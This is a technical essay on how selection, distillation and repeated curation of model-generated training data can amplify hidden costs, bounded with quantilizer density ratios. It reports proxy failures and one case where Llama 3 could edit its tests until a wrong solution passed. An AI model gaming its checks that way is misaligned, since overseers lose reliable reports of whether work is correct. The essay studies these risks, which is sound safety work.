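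Bai and colleagues expected that a pretrained model with enough prompting could eventually replace the model trained on human feedback. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built such a system, Self-Align, in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*. The pretrained LLaMA-65b wrote requests, then answered them using a prompt with 16 principles and five human-written demonstrations. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on the answers without the principles and demonstrations, so that it would answer the same way unprompted. Finally, they prompted the new model for longer answers and trained on those. People wrote fewer than 300 lines in all, and no stage used a reward.

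A quantilizer can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of 1/q, but neither procedure has such a limit. A prompt can make a response common that the writer would almost never have given otherwise. For example, the helpful model would rarely have refused the wifi request without the revision prompt's instruction to remove the harmful content. So a low hidden cost for the unprompted writer does not limit the cost of the revised or prompted answers. Someone would have to measure that cost directly.

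### The best answers as the next round's data

Developers more often use best-of-n sampling to pick the training data. In this method, called rejection sampling, they fine-tune the model on the responses that a reward model ranks highest, and the improved model can then write the candidates for another round. Lambert notes that the details, including how to choose the requests and the reward model, are poorly documented in the literature.

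Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is an early account that includes numbers. More recent examples are *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a model that handles images and text, and *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which covers the characters people chat with in Meta's apps. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) applies the idea to writing complete video games.

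| System | Source of the requests | Writer of the candidates | What is kept | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Human annotation | Usually the best model from the previous round, 10 to 30 answers per request | The answer with the highest reward-model score | 6 |
| Seed1.5-VL | Newly gathered hard problems | The latest model trained by reinforcement learning | Answers that a checker confirms as correct | 4 |
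| CharacterFlywheel | Conversations with users | The most suitable of several in-house models, k answers per request | The highest-scoring answer, if it clears a threshold | 15 model versions |
| *The Verifier is the Curriculum* | One-paragraph descriptions of games | The model from the previous round | Games that launch without errors | 3 |

Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 in rounds, starting from pretrained checkpoints, so each round affected the next largely through the data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes most of the training data as model-generated, and human annotations made up only 2.4% of the fine-tuning data for languages other than English. In early rounds the data contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, which Meta reduced with rules. Those faults were easy to see, but a harmful pattern that the reward model didn't penalize and no reader noticed would have stayed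 in the data.

The largest Llama 3 model did not improve when Meta trained it on its own code, and sometimes it got worse. Meta then had the model write both a solution and tests for it, ran them, and kept only the dialogues that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but later corrected. After a failure, the model could change either the code or the tests, so a wrong solution could pass if the model changed the tests to fit it.

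Meta also had earlier versions of Llama 3 grade other code samples for correctness and style. Keeping only samples with perfect grades lowered benchmark results, because it removed too many hard problems. To fix this, Meta revised some answers to the hardest problems until they got perfect grades. Rewriting an answer until a judge approves it puts no limit on how much more likely that answer can become, whereas choosing the best of 30 does.

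In Seed1.5-VL, the model writing the training examples changed from a pretrained text predictor to one optimized by reinforcement learning. The pretrained model wrote the first reasoning examples after seeing a few annotated by hand. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* calls these examples low-quality. From then on, each model trained by reinforcement learning supplied correct answers for the next round of fine-tuning. The checkers that had provided the reward also decided which answers were correct, so a wrong answer that a checker accepted could earn a reward in one stage and become a demonstration in the next. Filters removed endless repetition and overlong reasoning, but they targeted patterns the developers already knew about.

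The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) gives one example of the gain from such a cycle. When the developers added a round of rejection sampling before a second phase of reinforcement learning, the average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 60.37 to 62.24.

*Command A* (2025) describes a procedure in which a reward model scores completions from people and from recent versions of the model, and human-written ones remain for requests that the models fail to answer well. The human share of such data should therefore shrink as the models' scores rise. Higher scores need not mean a lower hidden cost, although *Command A* also reports that, in multilingual datasets, human evaluators found some model responses as good as or better than the human-written references.

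CharacterFlywheel shows a proxy failing in a deployed product. Its main reward model predicted which responses annotators would find engaging. To choose training data, Nie and colleagues also used predictions of whether the user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Seven of the eight versions they released after launch increased engagement. The exception was version 12. When the reward model scored responses in user conversations, version 12 won 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor, above the usual 50% to 65%, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9%.

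Nie and colleagues blame over-optimization during reinforcement learning, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. They could detect the problem because they measured engagement directly. But engagement is also a proxy for what is good for users, so a harm that kept people chatting would have looked like success in the same tests. Separate safety checks would have caught such a harm only if they covered it. The fine-tuning mix also contained Llama 3.1's own fine-tuning data, so the character models learned from answers that Meta had already selected for an earlier family of models.

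The game-writing experiment uses a simpler filter, a program that tries to launch each generated game. Filtering with a pass-or-fail test like this one is exactly equivalent to quantilizing with a proxy score of 1 for samples that pass and 0 for the rest. If a share s of the samples passes, then q = s, and the expected hidden cost of the kept samples is at most 1/s times that of the writer's unfiltered samples.

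The starting model's games launched cleanly 8.8% of the time on unfamiliar tasks. If the rate was the same on the training tasks, the first round of filtering could have multiplied the expected hidden cost by at most about 11. Three rounds raised the launch rate to 42.2%, making games that launch 4.8 times as common overall, though the increase may have been larger for some kinds of game. Each later round filters the output of a model trained on filtered data, so the limits on the increase in each round can multiply.

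A game can launch and still not be the one the user asked for. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* makes the general point that the filter "defines the next training distribution". A separate measure of how the games ran, not used in the selection, also rose over the three rounds, which is some evidence that the model learned more than how to pass the test.

In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), an already fine-tuned model answers a question n times and checks its own answers. It runs three kinds of check on each answer, repeating each check several times, and an answer enters the training data only if it passes every time. Repetition should remove answers that pass by luck, but it can't remove mistakes that the model consistently fails to recognize. Strict selection may make such mistakes a larger share of the remaining errors.

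### Human answers to generated requests

A model can also write only the requests, with existing human-written text as the responses. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, fine-tuned the pretrained model LLaMA on 3,200 human-written pairs to predict the request from the response. They then gave it 502,133 passages of human-written web text, and it proposed a request that each passage would answer.

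Many of these pairs were poor, so Li and colleagues had a second model, fine-tuned on the 3,200 pairs in the usual direction, rate all the generated pairs on a five-point scale. They trained a better model on the top-rated pairs, had it rate the whole collection again, and kept the 41,821 pairs that scored at least 4.5. Without this selection, adding more pairs did not improve the model.

With it, the results were good for the time. The GPT-4 judge preferred the 65-billion-parameter version's answers to those of text-davinci-003 in 83.7% of cases, compared with 71.8% for LLaMA fine-tuned on 9,000 human-written examples. Vicuna, a smaller model trained on ChatGPT's conversations, reached 89.0%, so imitating an optimized model still had an advantage by this measure.

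The final selection kept 8.3% of the passages, so no passage became more than about 12 times as common in the data as in the original collection. The second round did not raise this limit, because both rounds chose from the same fixed set of human passages. In the best-of-K procedures, by contrast, each round produces new answers from a model that earlier selection has already changed.

Human authorship alone doesn't show that the cost was low to begin with. The people who wrote these pages were not answering the requests that the model later attached to them, so their writing is not quite the human behaviour Taylor had in mind. An advertisement or a confident piece of bad medical advice may match its generated request perfectly and get a high rating.

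Patel and colleagues have expanded the approach to more than a billion pairs, enough to pretrain a model on nothing else. They turned about 18 million real user queries into templates and matched these to human-written documents. A small model then filled in the templates and marked the passages to copy as answers. At least 80% of each answer came word for word from the document. A separate judge model discarded pairs that scored below 4 out of 5. The small model had learned the task from examples produced with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model. Most of the words in the answers were written by people, but models trained to follow instructions selected them and wrote up to a fifth of the text.

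## Instruction data written by a stronger model

GPT-3 earned better human ratings after fine-tuning on text-davinci-003's answers than on its own answers. Many developers use this method, called distillation, in which they fine-tune one model, the student, to imitate responses written by a stronger model, the teacher. The teacher has usually been trained with reinforcement learning, even when the student never has been. Leading AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

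The simplest form of distillation needs only the teacher's text. If developers can also see the probabilities the teacher assigns to each next token, they can train the student to match them by minimizing a KL divergence between the two models. The forward KL divergence averages over what the teacher writes, while the reverse averages over what the student writes and penalizes text that is improbable under the teacher. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) explains that a small student trained with the forward version spreads its probability to cover everything the teacher might write, and so gives some to invalid text.

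Fine-tuning on a teacher's responses minimizes the forward KL divergence from the teacher to the student, so the weakness that Cohen and colleagues found in models that imitate people also applies to models that imitate other models.

### Alpaca and the model behind it

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) showed in *Alpaca* how cheap distillation could be. They used text-davinci-003 and a simplified Self-Instruct procedure to generate 52,000 instruction-response pairs for less than $500 in OpenAI fees. Fine-tuning the pretrained LLaMA 7B on these pairs took three hours on eight GPUs, which would cost less than $100 at most cloud providers.

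Five of the researchers then compared Alpaca with its teacher, text-davinci-003, on the Self-Instruct test requests, without knowing which model had written which answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. Alpaca had also learned from its teacher to give short answers. But it seemed to make up facts more often than its teacher, and it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

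Alpaca was not trained on a reward, but its data came from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* confirms this and refers readers to OpenAI's model index. OpenAI trained the previous version, text-davinci-002, on human demonstrations and high-scoring model samples. Microsoft Learn's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* reproduces OpenAI's list, which describes text-davinci-003 as an improvement on text-davinci-002. If OpenAI built text-davinci-003 directly on text-davinci-002, both curation and reinforcement learning shaped the model that wrote Alpaca's data.

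For a quantilizer that samples from Alpaca, the hidden cost therefore depends partly on how text-davinci-003 behaved. The 52,000 responses survive, but researchers can no longer measure the teacher's behavior by drawing new samples, because OpenAI withdrew it from its service on January 4, 2024.

### Reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models write out their working, often thousands of words of it, before they answer. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek produced such traces and trained other companies' models on them. The process had five steps:

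1. They trained the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, without human demonstrations. A response earned a reward for a correct final answer and for following a set format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 77.9% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, up from 15.6% at the start.
2. R1-Zero mixed languages and was hard to read. The researchers had it solve thousands of problems and kept the correct, readable solutions. People rewrote some of these in a conversational first person, and a model rewrote more in the same style. The researchers then fine-tuned the pretrained model on the results.
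3. They trained this new model with more reinforcement learning, adding a reward for staying in one language.
4. The model from step 3 wrote several solutions to each of a large set of problems, and the researchers kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in total. They added about 200,000 samples of other kinds, such as writing and translation, and took part of these from the fine-tuning data of an earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V3.
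5. They fine-tuned four Qwen and two Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on these 800,000 samples. The students had no reinforcement learning.

The students did very well for the time. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, while a Qwen model of the same size trained instead with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning solved 47.0%. A developer with access to a good teacher therefore had a strong reason to train on its outputs.

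The teacher in step 4 was an unfinished version of R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on the same data and then ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. The students trained on reasoning traces generated before that round, so the traces came from a model trained mainly to get answers right.

Even the finished R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions in one of DeepSeek's safety tests, run without the separate filter that the company recommends. If each unsafe answer counts as a harm of 1, the cost bound on those questions would exceed 1 for any q below about 25%, and so would rule out nothing. The questions were meant to provoke unsafe answers, so the rate on ordinary requests should be much lower.

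### How much of the data models write

Text-davinci-003 wrote every response in Alpaca's data. In DeepSeek's data, the share written by the reward-trained model depends on whether one counts samples or tokens.

| Domain | Samples | Share of samples | Average tokens per sample | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49% | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26% | 7,436 | 36% |
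| Science | 10,124 | 1% | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1% | 2,739 | 1% |
| General requests | 177,812 | 22% | 1,420 | 6% |

General requests make up 22% of the samples but only 6% of the tokens, because their responses are short. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token equal weight, so the other four domains supply about 94% of the text that a student model learns to imitate. The model from step 3 wrote most of that text. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reasoning for some of the general requests, and people checked it.

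People still influenced this data. Many of the problems came from textbooks and programming contests, and human editors set the style of the early traces. But the student imitates the solutions, and models wrote almost all of them.

### A machine's habits in place of a person's

Carey trusted human demonstrations on the grounds that a designer would be unlikely to overlook a mistake that teachers often make. That reason applies much less to R1's traces. Guo and colleagues left out human demonstrations at the start because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit the model, and they hoped it would find better ones that people do not use. The reward checked the final answer and the format but did not constrain the reasoning that led to the answer. It would not have penalized a bad reasoning habit that left the answer unchanged, and the designer might never have seen a person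 with the same habit.

The KL penalty in R1-Zero's training did little to preserve the pretrained model's behaviour. Its weight was only 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, so the penalty set no limit on the total distance from the pretrained model over the 10,400 steps. The average rate of correct answers to the AIME problems rose about fivefold, from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a hidden fault that tended to accompany correct answers could have grown as much.

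The finished traces still read like a person thinking aloud. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 writes "I" more often because Guo and colleagues found that users preferred it. They warn that this style may lead readers to trust the traces more than they should, and they attribute the style mainly to their own engineering. The human tone of a student's reasoning is therefore poor evidence that its hidden cost resembles a person's.

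A teacher's training can also make the base distribution less harmful. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on ChatGPT's answers. The students wrote less toxic text than before and learned to decline questionable requests much as ChatGPT did. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid such harms, and the students benefited without any safety training of their own. Other preferences and biases can pass to a student in the same way, including ones nobody intended.

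### Less variety to choose from

A quantilizer can improve on plain imitation only if some of its options score higher than others. Reinforcement learning makes a teacher model more likely to give answers that earn reward, and curation discards much of the rest, so the teacher's answers probably vary less than those of many different people.

Gudibande and colleagues measured this indirectly by having ChatGPT answer the same questions twice. When the first answer contained a list, the second did too in 83% of cases, and the lengths of the two answers had a correlation of 0.67. Their most heavily trained student matched ChatGPT's answers almost as closely, at 81% and 0.62, whereas the pretrained LLaMA scored 13% and −0.11. These results show that ChatGPT had strong formatting habits and that students acquired them, but the comparison included no human answers, and people may have strong habits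 too.

Repeated sampling from R1 shows more directly what selection can gain. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems in a single attempt, and for 90.0% at least one of 64 attempts was right. A perfect checker choosing among 64 attempts would add about 10 percentage points, while best-of-64 sampling can multiply the expected hidden cost by up to 64. The gain is small partly because R1 already solved most of the problems in one attempt.

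Under Taylor's guarantee, selection adds less when a teacher's answers vary less in proxy score. In the earlier example, with proxy scores spread evenly from 0 to 10 and an expected base cost of 0.1, selection raised the guarantee from 4.9 to about 8.6. If a teacher's answers have the same average score of 5 but range only from 4.5 to 5.5, the guarantee becomes 5.5 − 0.5q − 0.1/q, which peaks at about 5.05 when q ≈ 0.45. Selection then adds only 0.15, compared with 3.7 before. With q = 0.1 the guarantee is 4.45, which is lower than the 4.9 from imitation.

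This matters little if the typical answer is already good, because the designer can keep q near 1 and the hidden cost then stays near its base level. This was also the argument for learning Sudoku from a machine. But if the designer wants an unusual approach that only 1% of a student's responses take, a quantilizer needs a q of about 0.01 to return mostly those responses, and the bound then allows a hundred times the base cost.

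### Teachers that nobody outside can check

Taori and colleagues named their teacher, and DeepSeek described its own. In other cases, the developer and the owner of the supposed teacher disagree about what happened. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models in order to improve their own. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method but objects to its use without permission.

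In June Anthropic made a similar claim about Alibaba. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, as saying that the accusations are meant to hold back Chinese AI and that the whole industry uses distillation. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's questions. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* later put the number of training queries linked to Alibaba at 151 million. In September OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, as *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports.

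US government agencies have accused six Chinese companies of model distillation, and Anthropic has attributed distillation campaigns to seven. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that these disclosures do not measure how much the Chinese industry relies on distillation. The accusers are competitors of the accused or a rival government. Even an accurate count of queries would not show how much of a student model's fine-tuning data came from those queries, or how the developer selected the answers.

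Anthropic argues that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This seems to conflict with the finding that models trained to imitate ChatGPT learned to refuse as it did. The difference may come from the requests sent to the teacher. Gudibande and colleagues used a broad mix of conversations that users had shared, and some of these presumably contained refusals. A developer who wants a teacher's coding ability would ask for code and get few refusals for the student to learn from. An outsider would need to know both the teacher and the requests to judge which safeguards a student is likely to have.

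A pretrained model can also learn from a stronger model without anyone planning it. DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base on web pages and e-books and deliberately added no synthetic data, but the researchers noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To show that reinforcement learning alone could produce reasoning, they repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B. They chose this model because it was released in August 2024, a month before the first public reasoning model, so it could not have learned from reasoning traces. For pretrained models released after that first reasoning model, the release date can't rule this out.

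An owner can even train a teacher so that students learn poorly from it. Zhan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a teacher for doing its tasks well and for writing text to which a typical student would assign low probability. The teacher still performed well, but the performance of students trained on its data collapsed. A developer would notice a collapse and stop using that teacher, but the experiment shows that a teacher's good performance doesn't guarantee that its data is good for a student.

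A designer can estimate the hidden cost of a quantilizer's base distribution from its history only if that history is known. If the teacher is undisclosed, the designer can't tell which rewards shaped the behaviour that the student copied, so any estimate has to come from testing the student itself.

### Copying the style before the skill

Gudibande and colleagues also tested what students learn from a teacher. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowdworkers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests and rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal or better.

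On a set of factual questions, however, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score fell from 20 to 15 after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% for LLaMA to 98% for the students. In one example, the student's explanation of a point about machine learning had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was entirely wrong.

Confident errors of this kind are a typical hidden flaw. The crowdworkers often missed them, and so did GPT-4 when used as a judge. A reward model trained on such ratings would probably miss them too. If it scored the confident tone higher, a quantilizer that used it as its proxy utility would select for the errors.

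Gudibande and colleagues concluded that broad imitation could not close the gap without far more data or a better pretrained model. Narrow imitation worked much better. After training on about 6,000 factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written, the same LLaMA model scored 27. DeepSeek's students had a narrow focus, much more data and stronger pretrained models, so their success in mathematics fits these findings.

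But those students also copied some of R1's behaviour only superficially. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people took on the same problems in arithmetic, logic and everyday causal judgement. R1 tended to write more on problems that took people longer, with a correlation of 0.64. For its six students the average correlation was 0.34, lower than the 0.53 for ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The students wrote about as much as R1 overall, but they divided that length differently among the problems.

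The students still gave more correct answers than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions, averaging 90.0% against 85.7%. Most of the gain was in formal reasoning. Accuracy on syllogisms was 96.4% against 83.9%, while accuracy on everyday causal judgements was 67.1% against 64.8%. So the students had learned skills as well as the long-winded style. Hu and colleagues argue that students don't learn when to think harder by imitating the teacher, because fine-tuning treats filler and decisive steps alike. The evidence comes from six students of a single teacher, and DeepSeek may not have built them from the instruction-tuned versions.

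How much a student gets from a trace also depends on the student's size. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models the first quarter, half or three quarters of 1,000 correct solutions and had them finish each one. A model with 0.6 billion parameters reached the right answer 71.0% of the time, and one with 4 billion 91.9% of the time. On the solutions that were hardest for the smallest model to continue, the rates were 48.0% and 84.8%. A small student given part of a correct solution can thus still continue it in a way its teacher would not have.

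Some developers try to prevent this with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher rates the text through its token probabilities, using the reverse KL divergence. Zhan and colleagues tested how well such ratings track correctness by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. On mathematics, the teachers rated the wrong answer higher for 22% to 39% of the questions, depending on the models and the test. On one set of graduate-level questions, a 32-billion-parameter teacher did so for 65.6%. Even a strong teacher's ratings of a weaker student's work may therefore be unreliable.

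The same measurements suggest how hard it is to derive a student's hidden cost from its teacher's. Before any distillation, the two smallest Qwen models in the study, with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, differed by a KL divergence of about 0.2 per token on mathematics, which added up to more than 800 over a whole response. Distillation narrows the gap, but even at 0.01 per token, the total would be about 54 for a response of 5,355 tokens, the average length in DeepSeek's data. That corresponds to a density ratio of more than 10²³ between student and teacher. Much of this difference may be harmless variation in wording, but a bound that multiplies the teacher's cost by the largest density ratio would still be useless. A designer would have to compare how often the teacher and the student do each kind of harm.

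## How selection accumulates from one model to the next

A student can differ from its teacher because it copies its training data imperfectly or because that data is a selection from what the teacher wrote. If copying were perfect, only selection would separate the newest model from the people at the start of the chain. A designer who trusted those people but none of the models could then still calculate a bound by multiplying together the largest density ratio from each step.

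### A bound that reaches back to people

Let H(a), T(a), S(a) and Q(a) be the probabilities that people, the teacher, the student and the quantilizer give to output a. Suppose that the teacher makes no output more than r times as likely as people do. The developers draw K answers from the teacher for each request, keep the best one and fine-tune the student on it. By the limit on best-of-K sampling, a student that reproduces the winners exactly makes no output more than K times as likely as the teacher does. The quantilizer adds its usual factor of 1/q:

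Q(a) ≤ S(a)/q ≤ K·T(a)/q ≤ (Kr/q)·H(a).

Multiplying by the hidden cost c(a) and summing over all outputs, as in Taylor's proof, shows that the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most Kr/q times that of humans. This inference combines Taylor's bound with the limit on best-of-K sampling. With r = 5, K = 4 and q = 0.1, the factor is 200. If people cause some harm once in 100,000 answers, the quantilizer causes it at most once in 500 answers.

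An output's probability increases by the full product only if every step favours that output, which happens when developers use the same reward each time. *BOND* points out that taking the best of N samples from a model that already reproduces best-of-N is equivalent to taking the best of N² from the original model, and that M rounds are equivalent to best-of-N^M. Five rounds of best-of-4 are therefore equivalent to a single best-of-1,024. If the highest-reward output originally had a probability of one in a million, its probability rises to about 0.1%, almost exactly 1,024 times as high.

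If the reward changes between rounds, a later round can partly undo an earlier increase in an output's frequency. One round of best-of-4 makes a rare output four times as common if it ranks first, but halves its frequency if it ranks in the middle (4 × 0.5³ = 0.5). A fault therefore becomes much more common only if successive rewards all rate it highly. Reward models trained on similar human ratings could easily share such a fault.

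### The contribution of reinforcement learning

The factor r covers everything that happened between people and the teacher, which usually includes reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If that training problem is solved exactly, r has a limit. The exact solution, which Beirami and colleagues also give, multiplies each output's original probability by exp(reward/b), where b is the weight of the penalty (the earlier β), and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the multiplier is at most exp(R/b). Rescaling divides by the average multiplier, which is at least 1, so no output becomes more than exp(R/b) times as likely as before.

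With R = 1, this limit is 2.7 for b = 1, about 22,000 for b = 0.1, and 485 million for b = 0.05. The weight of 0.001 in R1-Zero's training would give e¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too large to be a useful limit. The true increase can be much smaller than the limit. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the proxy scores differ by at most 0.16, so b = 0.01 gives a limit of e¹⁶, or nearly nine million, but C's probability rose only from 2% to 23%.

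Actual training does not guarantee even this limit. The formula describes the best possible solution, but a real training run stops at other probabilities, and no part of the procedure compares each output's probability with its old value. In their experiment with the silent teacher, Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was "swamped and ignored", and a penalty heavy enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore capped the total KL divergence instead, but this cap still permits a very large density ratio for a rare output.

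### Why KL divergences do not chain

Small KL divergences at each step do not imply a small divergence overall. A simple example with coins proves Cohen and colleagues' point that an agent can match an imitator and still be far from the trusted person. Suppose the trusted coin never lands heads, while the imitator's coin and the agent's coin each land heads 1% of the time. The agent's divergence from the imitator is 0 and the trusted coin's divergence from the imitator is about 0.01, but the agent's divergence from the trusted coin is infinite. If the trusted coin landed heads once in a billion tosses, the agent's divergence from it would be only about 0.15, but heads would still be ten million times as likely under the agent.

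The coin example compares the imitator with the trusted source in one direction and the agent with the imitator in the other. Divergences can also fail to add up when every comparison runs from the newer model to the older one. *BOND* recommends many rounds of best-of-n with a small n, such as 2, updating the comparison model along the way. When individual answers are improbable, as long ones are, the KL divergence of best-of-n is very close to its upper bound, log n − (n − 1)/n. The divergence is 0.19 for one round of best-of-2, so the sum over ten rounds is 1.9. But the ten rounds together are equivalent to best-of-1,024, whose divergence from the original model is 5.9.

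The divergences do not simply add up, because each is an average over different outputs. The student's divergence from people equals its divergence from the teacher plus the average of log(T/H) over the student's outputs, where T and H are the probabilities of an output under the teacher and under people. The teacher's divergence from people is the average of the same logarithm over the teacher's outputs. The student's average is higher because selection moves it towards outputs that the teacher had already made more common. A maximum over all outputs does not depend on who writes them, so the logarithms of the maximum density ratios do add up, here to ten times ln 2, which is ln 1,024, or about 6.9.

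### What fitting to samples leaves open

The chain of inequalities assumed that each student reproduces its data exactly, but fine-tuning only lightly penalizes a student for giving some probability to answers that never occur in its data. If a student puts 0.1% of its probability on answers that its teacher would never write, its average loss rises by about 0.001, while the ratio of the student's density to the teacher's is infinite for those answers.

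*BOND* compares training objectives for a small language model that learned to imitate its own best-of-8 summaries of news articles. The reward favored summaries that followed from the article. One version minimized the forward KL divergence, as in ordinary fine-tuning, another minimized the reverse, and a third minimized an equal mixture of the two. The forward version earned less reward than the other two, and the mixture kept both divergences low. However, the reverse divergence is an average, so it sets no maximum density ratio.

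| Step | Largest increase in any output's probability |
|---|---|
| Quantilizing | 1/q |
| Best-of-K sampling | K |
| Keeping the share s of samples that pass a test | 1/s |
| Exact optimum with a KL penalty | exp(R/b) |
| Reinforcement learning in practice | No known limit |
| Fine-tuning a student on samples | No known limit |

Later selection can also amplify an error in copying. Suppose that people never cause some harm, but the first student mistakenly learns to cause it once in 100,000 answers, and those answers get the highest reward. Four further rounds of best-of-4 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make the harm 2,560 times as common, or about 2.6% of answers. To allow for such errors, a designer would have to add a term to the human cost for each student's own mistakes, multiplied by the effect of all later selection.

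### Where repeated curation leads

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse the effects of curation over many generations of models in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They are motivated by the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. The user picks one to enlarge, and the enlarged pictures go into a public dataset that can be used to train later models. In their mathematical version, a model produces K samples and a person picks one with probability proportional to e raised to that sample's reward. The next model learns the distribution of the picks exactly, without ever receiving the reward itself.

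No output can become more than K times as common in one round. When people choose with some randomness, the increase is smaller. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and K = 4, even the best output becomes at most 1.9 times as common, because people often pick one of the other three outputs.

Many rounds of weak selection can add up to strong selection. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^reward rises in every round by an amount proportional to its variance, so progress stops only when all remaining outputs have the same reward. If the first model gives some probability to outputs with the highest possible reward, the models converge to producing only those outputs, in their original proportions. This limit is a quantilizer of the first model, with q equal to the share of the first model's outputs that had the highest reward. If that share was one in a million, the final density ratio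 is a million, even though no single round raises any output's probability more than K-fold.

The change can go unnoticed for many rounds. If the top-ranked output starts with a probability of one in a million and each round uses best-of-4, its probability is 0.1% after five rounds, 6% after eight, 65% after ten and 98% after eleven. A developer who looked at samples in the first five rounds would probably not have seen that output.

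Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on an image generator trained on ten classes of small photographs. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator ended up producing aeroplanes almost exclusively. In another run the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it judged most likely, so the reward was not designed to favour any class. The class proportions still became increasingly unequal, a side effect that was easy to measure. Presumably the classifier was surer about some classes than others.

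These results assume one fixed reward. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, prove that with several reward functions the model can, under certain conditions, settle on a stable mixture of outputs that different rewards favour. This preserves variety but does not limit hidden cost, since people may very rarely have produced the outputs in each favoured group. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) assumes that people's tastes drift towards what the model produces. If the model trains only on synthetic data, it ends up producing just one of several possible outputs, and a slight early preference can decide which. People's later ratings would also be a weaker check on the model, because it had helped to shape them.

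*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies loops in which several models interact. Density ratios still multiply in these loops. If a student exactly reproduces a mixture of several teachers' answers, its density ratio is at most the weighted average of theirs.

### Adding reference data in every round

Ferbach and colleagues show that a loop can keep some of the benefit of curation without moving arbitrarily far from a fixed reference distribution, if the developers add data from that distribution in each round. The reference may be real data or the output of the first model. Let L be the ratio of curated synthetic data to reference data. If L is below 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence from the reference never exceeds −log(1 − L(K − 1)), however many rounds follow. The average of e^reward still ends up higher than under the reference.

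Their proof works through the density ratio, which is the quantity that matters for hidden cost. Suppose the current model makes no output more than M times as likely as the reference does. Curation can raise that to KM. The next model learns from a mixture in which the reference has weight 1/(1 + L) and the curated data has weight L/(1 + L), so its largest density ratio is at most

(1 + LKM)/(1 + L).

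If M is at most 1/(1 − L(K − 1)), so is the new value. M starts at 1, below this ceiling, so it never exceeds it. Ferbach and colleagues use the ceiling only to limit the KL divergence, but combining it with Taylor's bound implies that, if the reference data is human, a quantilizer built on any generation has an expected hidden cost of at most 1/(q(1 − L(K − 1))) times the human cost.

In simpler form, the condition on L is that the synthetic share of the data must be less than 1/K. The limit is 25% for K = 4 and about 3.3% for K = 30, the most candidates Meta drew per request for Llama 3.

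The table gives the largest possible density ratio for K = 4, assuming that every model learns its data exactly.

| Round | All synthetic | Half synthetic (L = 1) | One-sixth synthetic (L = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 64 | 11.5 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 256 | 23.5 | 2.2 |
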